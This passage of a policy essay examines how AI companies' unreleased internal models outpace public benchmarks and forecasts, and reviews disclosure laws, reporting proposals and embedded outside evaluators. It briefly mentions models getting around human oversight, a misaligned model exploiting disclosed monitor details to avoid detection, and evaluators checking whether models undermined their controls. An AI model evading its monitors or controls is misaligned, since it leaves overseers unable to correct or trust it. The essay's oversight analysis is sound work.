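Pachocki's proposed limits would require such a comparison. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, but he set no initial limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Whoever reached the limit first would have to wait while the others caught up. A company sure of its lead would therefore give up some of its advantage by agreeing, while one that suspected a rival was ahead would have more to gain. OpenAI can't be certain which position it is in, because neither it nor Anthropic can see the other's best model.

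Developers could also pull ahead while keeping to such a limit. Reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki concedes. If thezvi reads the graph correctly, almost all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training models to reason this way, so a rival watching only perplexity would have seen almost no progress.

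## How does the gap affect what the public and policymakers know?

Journalists, lawmakers and voters mostly rely on published test scores, while rivals can also count a company's chips, hire its former staff and check its proofs. Nearly all published scores describe models that people outside the company can use, so when staff already have a stronger model, the scores show where the company stood some weeks or months earlier.

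### One measurement, from test to chart

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a public chart that many forecasters use to follow AI progress. METR gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks, runs each one six times, and compares the agent's success with the time skilled people need. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

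Claude Mythos Preview took much longer to reach the chart. Anthropic's staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, METR tested an early version in March, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. METR added it to the chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks after the test and 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model. At the current pace, task horizons grow by about half in 73 days.

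Secrecy explains only part of the delay. METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and the number is solid enough to defend, so it could not have published before the announcement on 7 April. METR attributes other gaps to limited capacity, software that breaks during testing, and the work of checking runs. In early September, its list of updates still ended on 8 May and included no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, although all three were public.

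The new entry was also for an older version of the model, although Anthropic's partners had been using a stronger one since April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking tasks, while the April version was well ahead. On the day METR added Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart can therefore show that a model has passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

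On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, meaning that the model completes tasks of that length four times out of five. Anthropic had been using the model internally since February. The highest figure on the chart in late April was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so an official who checked on 7 May would have found about half the value METR published the next day.

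While they waited, some readers made their own estimates. A commenter on a LessWrong discussion page, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, converted Anthropic's published score on a coding test into an 80% horizon of 11 hours, about 3.5 times METR's figure. The commenter distrusted the method because nobody knew how high a model could score on that test. METR had tested a weaker version of the model, so some of the difference is real.

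### Which yardsticks cover unreleased models

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards or developers' reports. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. It uses its own tests and the leaderboards to counter this, but that safeguard is weakest for a model that outsiders can't run.

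| Yardstick | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Not until the developer makes the model public. METR counted Mythos Preview's limited release. |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | Only if at least four benchmark results are available |
| Epoch's index of hacking ability | It includes Mythos Preview, because partners and government testers published scores |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | Yes, but only Anthropic can run it |
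| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Yes, but it uses OpenAI's private code |

OpenAI's post on its long-horizon model gave no benchmark scores, so Epoch could not have placed the model on its index. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic does score its unreleased models, but its version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and few results link them to Epoch's benchmarks.

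The public measures also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so a model missing from METR's chart is missing there too.

### Forecasts built on public scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys members of the public, AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. In late 2025 it asked how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

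The forecasting error is smaller than it looks. A reader of that post pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the experts had forecast for 2026. But the institute had also found before that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

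Forecasters missed again in spring 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. While the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, already above the public's median.

In a third forecast, from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. About a year later, Levent Alpöge published a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he produced with Claude. An early success doesn't refute the forecast, but it is another case of progress arriving sooner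 than the experts thought likely.

### How much of the error could a hidden lead explain?

All three forecasts were about what the public would see, so a steady internal lead would not have misled the forecasters. If companies always release a model four months after their staff get it, public scores rise at the same rate as internal ones, with a four-month delay. A forecaster who extends the public trend will then predict the next public score correctly.

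When internal models' lead over public ones grows, outsiders underestimate the rate of progress. Suppose the lead grows from two months to six over a year in which internal models' time horizons double every four months. Internal horizons grow eightfold, but public models gain only eight months of progress, so their horizons grow fourfold and outsiders calculate a doubling time of six months. When the companies release the models they have held back, public scores jump above the outsiders' forecasts.

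The spring survey makes it possible to estimate the two kinds of error separately. The experts forecast 3.4 hours, about 2.3 times the 1.5 hours on METR's chart when the survey opened. The table shows what they would have forecast with a different starting point or faster growth over the remaining eight months.

| Starting point | With the growth experts expected (2.3 times) | With doubling every four months (4 times) |
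|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, the published figure | 3.4 hours | 6 hours |
| 3.1 hours, the Mythos Preview result | 7 hours | 12.4 hours |

On these assumptions, the unpublished measurement lowered the forecast by a factor of about 2, and the panellists' expectation of slow growth lowered it by a further factor of about 1.8. The first factor may be too large, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey opened and some panellists may have allowed for it. If they did, they expected even slower growth, and that expectation explains more of the error. The last column may also be too high, because Mythos Preview was above the trend and later models may not keep up that pace.

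A hidden lead explains much less of the other two misses. OpenAI may have had GPT-5.2 internally when the panel answered, which could account for the surprise in 2026. But the panel did not expect that score until the end of 2030, and no known internal lead comes close to five years. The research version of Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis probably did not exist in 2025.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, two researchers at the AI Futures Project pushed back their predictions during 2025 for the first AI that can outperform the best programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date to late 2029, citing slightly slower progress than he had expected, and Eli Lifland moved his to early 2032. They made another major update in April 2026, when METR's time horizons were doubling every four months. A hidden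 lead can make outsiders underestimate progress, but it can't explain why these two overestimated it.

Even people close to the data have underestimated AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR wrote that predictions made on 14 January felt "much too conservative" a month later. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) acknowledges that its author "completely failed to anticipate" the jump to Mythos Preview.

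Some forecasters now also use evidence from inside the companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a twofold speed-up from AI assistance. Its evidence ranges from a METR study that found a gain of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low, to an Anthropic staff survey with an average gain of four times. METR's doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey also apply to forecasts that use such surveys. The earlier survey covered only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on it.

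### What the public expects

There may be no survey that asks people if they know AI companies use stronger models than they sell. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of its spring survey mentions no question about internal use. The closest evidence comes from interviews by Field and colleagues, in which one researcher called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

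The institute's results show that the public expects slower progress than specialists do. Asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Over the nine months to spring 2026, estimates of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. These gaps don't measure ignorance of internal models, though, because someone who pays little attention to AI would choose a late date even if companies released every model immediately.

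Officials vary more in what they know. Some get private notice, as the White House did about GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, a single science adviser in the California governor's emergency office reviews the developers' reports on internal use. Lawmakers who don't see such reports have the same charts as the public.

### The public in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others published in April 2025, is a detailed story about one possible future in which the gap is at its widest. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for these events, but their median dates were later, and they warned that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

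In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In January 2027 its model Agent-2 triples the pace of its research on methods, and the company decides not to release the model. Only the team, the company's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do. By May OpenBrain also has the stronger Agent-3, but most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress, because very few people have access to the new models and the truth sounds like science fiction. British officials know nothing about the new models, because OpenBrain's promise to share models before deployment covered only external deployment.

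In July, rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a weaker and cheaper version of its internal model. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about its behaviour to the New York Times.

A six-month gap leaves the public further behind in the AI 2027 scenario than it does today. In the scenario's March 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's research on methods four times as fast. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and half to more computing, so overall progress is about 2.5 times as fast. At that rate, a public six months behind has missed 15 months of ordinary progress. Anthropic, by contrast, had seen no sustained doubling of its pace by September 2026.

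As in the scenario, companies restricted access to some models in 2026, and worried employees talked to the press. But the real companies revealed more, since the public heard about both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before it could use them.

Soon after the scenario came out, critics disputed the secrecy it described. In its reply, the AI Futures Project quotes Max Harms, who expected companies to release models as strong as Agent-3. He also thought the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, in which case releasing them would do little to close the gap in awareness. Anton Leicht argued that companies must keep deploying successful products to justify the investment they need. The AI Futures Project replied that private demonstrations could satisfy investors for the year or so that it expected the fastest progress to last. It pointed to Safe Superintelligence,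 which investors valued at $30 billion before it had made a product.

The authors also predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. They attributed this partly to secrecy, but noted that the poll's results are hard to shift anyway. Climate change had recently scored 1%, even though it is not secret.

### The charge of publicity

Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may have seen something in-house that the panel hasn't. They may also be exaggerating, because companies benefit from impressing investors, recruits and governments. People interviewed by Field and colleagues described a culture of boasting about capabilities, which they gave as a reason why internal advances would become known.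 That culture is also a reason to discount what companies claim.

A company can exaggerate an unreleased model's abilities with less risk of being caught, because nobody outside the company can run the model to check, whereas customers discover exaggerated claims about a released product within days. If the company never releases the model, the claim may never be corrected. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is especially convenient because it makes the company look both powerful and responsible.

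Sceptics often cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model because people might misuse it, for example to write fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts that some researchers approved of the caution, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI began releasing larger versions in stages in May and released the full model in November. The harms it had feared had not appeared, perhaps partly because similar models were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate.

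That history shows that withholding a model is weak evidence that the model is powerful. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, since a company can overestimate a danger in good faith.

Anthropic offered more evidence when it restricted Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder, the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had written two working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. Anthropic ran the test itself, but the maintainers of public software can check whether a reported bug is real.

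In June 2026 Epoch AI compared Anthropic's claims with all the public evidence it could find. It combined about fifteen tests and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some early sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

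The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding new flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

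Epoch AI could test these claims because Anthropic had given the model to partners and government testers. Outsiders have far less to compare when a model never leaves the company, as with Anthropic's Model 2. METR has examined a few such models directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at tasks that need strategic judgement.

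METR's report is good evidence that the companies' claims are not only marketing. It is less useful to the public for comparing companies, because METR tried not to invite such comparisons. It also goes out of date quickly. The assessment ended on 16 March and the report came out in May, by which time OpenAI was already using its long-horizon model.

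## Can internal use be made visible to outsiders?

METR could examine unreleased models in early 2026 because four companies agreed to give it access. A law can require a company to report on its internal models. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers internal deployment at least in part, but the information disclosed under all three goes mainly to officials. A developer can comply while its rivals and the public learn very little about its best model.

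### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, a company takes on duties when it places an AI model or system on the market, or when it puts a system into service. Article 3(11) counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which describes the law as it stood in January 2026, interprets this as covering a system that a company uses only in-house, if that use is within the EU.

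General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude complicate this, because Article 2(1) mentions them only in connection with placing them on the market. Suppose a developer connects an unreleased model to its code and servers, and staff in Paris use the result as a coding agent. The agent is an AI system, and the developer has put it into service for its own use. According to recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a developer that does this with its own model should also count as having placed the model on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would then apply, even though no customer has used the model.

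Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself, and this reading has not been tested. A company whose staff used the model only in San Francisco could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so this exemption would end when staff start using the system for real work. Article 2(6) covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as a model trained to misbehave so that safety researchers can study it. According to the January paper, an agent that helps build the next commercial model should not qualify, because its purpose is to develop a product.

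Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. For models that pose systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm), signatories must assess the danger throughout the model's life, including before release. They must update their model reports when they give a model new tools or much more computing power, and they must report serious incidents within two to 15 days. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model report must also describe how the developer has used the model, including to build and test other models.

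Officials might not receive that report for a model that stays in-house. The Code requires it when a developer places a model on the market, so the January paper concludes that for internal systems regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework. But the paper also interprets recital 97 to mean that such a model counts as on the market. If that interpretation is right, the developer must submit the detailed report too.

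California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and state whether the incident involved internal use.

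The public learns much less, because SB 53 requires a public report on a model only when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A developer that keeps a model in-house has to publish its general framework but nothing about the model itself.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of these duties. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. They must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a model that staff use only in California may fall outside it.

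President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the signatories' pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

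| Measure | Does internal use trigger a duty? | What the developer reports | To whom and how often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the use is in the EU | Safety framework, serious incidents, possibly a detailed model report | EU AI Office; after material changes, and within 2 to 15 days of an incident | Not the full reports |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services; every three months, and within 15 days or 24 hours of an incident | The general framework |
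| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for models with a link to New York | As in California, plus registration | Department of Financial Services; every three months, and within 72 or 24 hours of an incident | The general framework |
| White House accord | No legal duty | Whatever the company and its evaluator agree | An evaluator that the company chooses; no legal deadline | Depends on the contract |

### What the laws leave out

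Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensive" internal use. OpenAI's research organisation, which uses agents heavily, would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether 20 researchers trying a new model for a fortnight would. The company makes the initial decision, and officials can't dispute it if they don't know about the trial.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies a second problem, which is that an internal system can change every day as staff train it further, connect it to new tools or make copies for different teams. Companies release public models in distinct versions because customers want a stable product. If an internal system improved steadily at the rate task horizons are growing, doubling every four months, it would gain about 0.6% a day, which no company would call a material change, but 68% over the 90 days between two summaries. Under the Californian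 and New York laws, a company sets its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. In the EU, a company must act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument.

Officials also have trouble knowing what to ask about. For example, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would need to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model in-house for years without meeting the bill's requirements, and outsiders would find out only if an employee spoke up.

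New York's registration rule partly solves this, because officials learn which companies to watch, though not which models those companies have. The summaries both states require contain no test data, so officials have to trust the company's description. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

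Employees could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires an anonymous channel for their concerns. An engineer who uses a hidden model daily but has no such responsibility is not covered. The January paper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

Later measures have done little to close these gaps. The accord encourages outside checks on companies' claims, but it doesn't expand what officials can compel. The public learned about Anthropic's Model 2 from a risk report that the company publishes under its own policy, which it can change. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. These are allegations, but if the figure is accurate, officials can learn a great deal about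 events inside a company, though in this case they did so only after the harm.

The January paper considers several remedies without choosing between them. A law could cover any model that a company relies on for important work, connects to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it. That targets the risk well, but officials would again depend on the company to tell them which models qualify. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could catch a harmless model that does millions of routine jobs and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely. Companies could also keep logs that inspectors may examine. This would help with systems that change daily, but the inspectors would need the skill to interpret the logs.

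### Fifteen questions for developers

Because the laws mostly let developers decide what goes in a report, Charnock and colleagues drew up 15 questions that they think a report on internal models should answer. They group the questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weigh what each answer would give away.

Rivals would gain most from the answers to the four questions on capabilities. One is how the internal model relates to public ones, for example whether it is a distilled version of one of them. The answer helps outsiders judge what safety training the model has had, but it could reveal a new pretraining run long before release. Charnock and colleagues would tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay.

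Another proposal is to report scores on a few public tests of research and programming ability, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The scores would show sudden jumps in the skills needed to automate AI research. The tests take a lot of computing power and care to run, and they become less informative as the strongest models approach the maximum score.

Developers would also report what share of their in-house computing for running models goes to internally deployed ones. A rising share suggests that AI is doing more of the research. To protect the company's strategy, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only a summary or a normalised figure. If the share rose from 20% to 50%, for example, an index starting at 100 would rise to 250. This would hide both percentages but still show rivals that the share had grown two and a half times, which is the information most likely to make them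 speed up. Where a summary could worsen a race, the paper proposes giving the figure only to regulators and to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

The last capability question is how far internal models differ from public ones in important areas, for example, whether they are much better at hacking. This is effectively a question about the size of the internal lead.

The three usage questions cover the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The answers show how far an error could spread before anyone noticed. They could also reveal how a company organises its research, or a use that no competitor has thought of. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and giving the details to trusted outsiders. They concede that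 this can't protect a company with poor practices from embarrassment.

For safety mitigations, the questions cover the safeguards in place, how the company has tried to defeat them, and the model's scores on tests of misalignment. Outsiders can use this information to find weaknesses. For example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new vulnerabilities. But attackers could also use it, as could a misaligned model trying to avoid detection. The paper therefore distinguishes between methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which a company can describe fairly freely, and the details of its monitors, which it should share only through secure channels. A rival would not learn much from either about how good the model is.

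The five governance questions cover which uses the company prohibits, what rules apply to staff, which worrying behaviours it watches for, how it updates its practices, and who has access. Of the four categories, governance reveals the least about capability. However, a company might avoid examining itself closely if it had to publish the results, or might use a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own.

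If developers will not answer all 15, Charnock and colleagues would start with four they consider valuable and low in risk: the behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond, its safety mitigations, the proportion of training changes that humans review, and the difference between internal and public models. To support including the last, they note that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies already cover internal models that go beyond public ones. That suggests companies can manage to report the difference, but not that rivals will react calmly. Charnock and colleagues accept that openness about AI research could intensify a race, but judge the risk minimal because outsiders could oversee developers better. Better oversight may make each developer more careful, but it won't stop a company from speeding up when it learns that it is behind.

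The timing of reports matters as much as their contents. A section in a model's system card would be convenient, but a model that never goes on sale might never get a card. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. The second condition is necessary because a fixed schedule can miss a short lead entirely. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview 42 days before its partners did. If a lead of that length starts on a random day, the chance that no scheduled report falls within it is 48/90, or 53%. But a company that must report every significant change may rush its reports or decide that few changes are significant.

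A company's report can also be false, though Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That deterrent is weakest for models that nobody outside the company tests, so the paper also calls for more outside access.

### How METR got access in early 2026

In its exercise, METR got such access without a law requiring it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole.

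No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent each one a draft a week before publication and made minor changes in response to comments. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies still had considerable influence. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. Each could also remove or anonymise its own information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought what was missing was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It rarely challenged redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its main conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more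 than the company needs the evaluation.

The right to leave silently is the most serious of these weaknesses. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is, and readers can't correct for this because they don't know which companies were invited.

METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, so it did not need to wait for a release. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

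### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised something closer to permanent access. Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised to match this with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access partly because outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, when staff may have been using earlier versions for months. Such a test also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses.

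Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see, how they report or who pays them.

Control over publication soon became a point of dispute. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether staff should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe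 all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

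METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish on terms similar to METR's. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report at this level.

Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. An obvious difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

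OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company and check, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine the controls on them during internal deployment. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

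*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

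Mowshowitz calls the programme welcome and the partners credible. He thinks it may satisfy the White House accord but falls short of Altman's September pledge. Other researchers agree that it falls short, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

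The rules about conversations matter because staff know which models their colleagues really use. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, even if the contracts allow them to talk.

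Judging by the published terms, Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's. Both are too new for their reports to show how much difference that makes. Each company also chose its own evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement.

### Regulators, assessors or everyone

A developer can reveal an internal model to regulators in confidence, to a trusted assessor, or to everyone. The choice affects what rivals believe, as a modified version of the example of companies A and B shows. A's best model scores 60. B sells a model that scores 50 and has one in-house that scores 60. A thinks B's best model is equally likely to score 50, 55 or 60, so it expects to be 5 points ahead.

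| B tells | What A learns | Lead A expects | What A could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator, in confidence | Nothing, unless someone leaks it or the regulator acts | 5 points | Very little from a short summary; much more from a leak of code or weights |
| A trusted assessor, who publishes only that B's internal model is better than its product | B has a model that scores 55 or 60 | 2.5 points | Methods, if an assessor's staff take them elsewhere |
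| Everyone, with scores | B has a model that scores 60 | 0 points | Any method that B describes |

None of these routes alone allows distillation, so the greater danger is that rivals copy methods. SB 53's summaries contain little worth stealing, but proposals to give officials the underlying test data, or even weights, would also make the government a target for theft. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that such access would require secure facilities and specialist staff, which regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already have.

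Confidential reports can help a regulator prevent accidents, but they neither alarm a close rival nor reassure a leader that it has room to slow down. In the race models, whether keeping rivals uninformed makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is and how close the companies are. A regulator's visible actions can still inform rivals. If California ordered a company to stop using an unreleased model, rivals would conclude that the company had a powerful one.

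An assessor can publish findings about safety without revealing much about capability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific claims by developers and report publicly on whether the claims hold. One claim Apollo will check at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use. A rival that reads the result learns whether OpenAI is being careful, but not whether it is ahead. Anthropic would need this kind of information to act on its promise to match competitors' precautions.

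Assessors could also help with Anthropic's other commitment, to delay its work when it is clearly ahead. In the earlier example, where each of four rivals had a 10% chance of secretly being close, Anthropic could be only 66% sure that none was. If an assessor with access to two of them reported that neither was close, Anthropic could be 81% sure. With three it could be 90% sure, and it would need a report on all four to be more than 95% sure. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the secrecy rules that make companies willing to let it in also stop it from sharing comparisons. A company would have to agree to let an assessor tell its competitors how far along it was, even if the answer was only yes or no.

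Publishing to everyone gives the public the most information, but it also shows rivals the most. A developer can limit what rivals learn by delaying publication, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for model families. At the current pace, a three-month delay makes a score on Epoch's index about 3.6 points out of date. That protects the developer, but a rival trying to check whether everyone is keeping to a slower pace needs newer information. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a yearly disaster rate of 0.11, firms could keep to a safe pace only if they saw each other's new capabilities within three months. A report every 90 days would just meet that limit. Apollo's four-month pilot would miss it if its findings on internal deployment came out only at the end, and confidential reports to a regulator would not shorten the delay for rivals.
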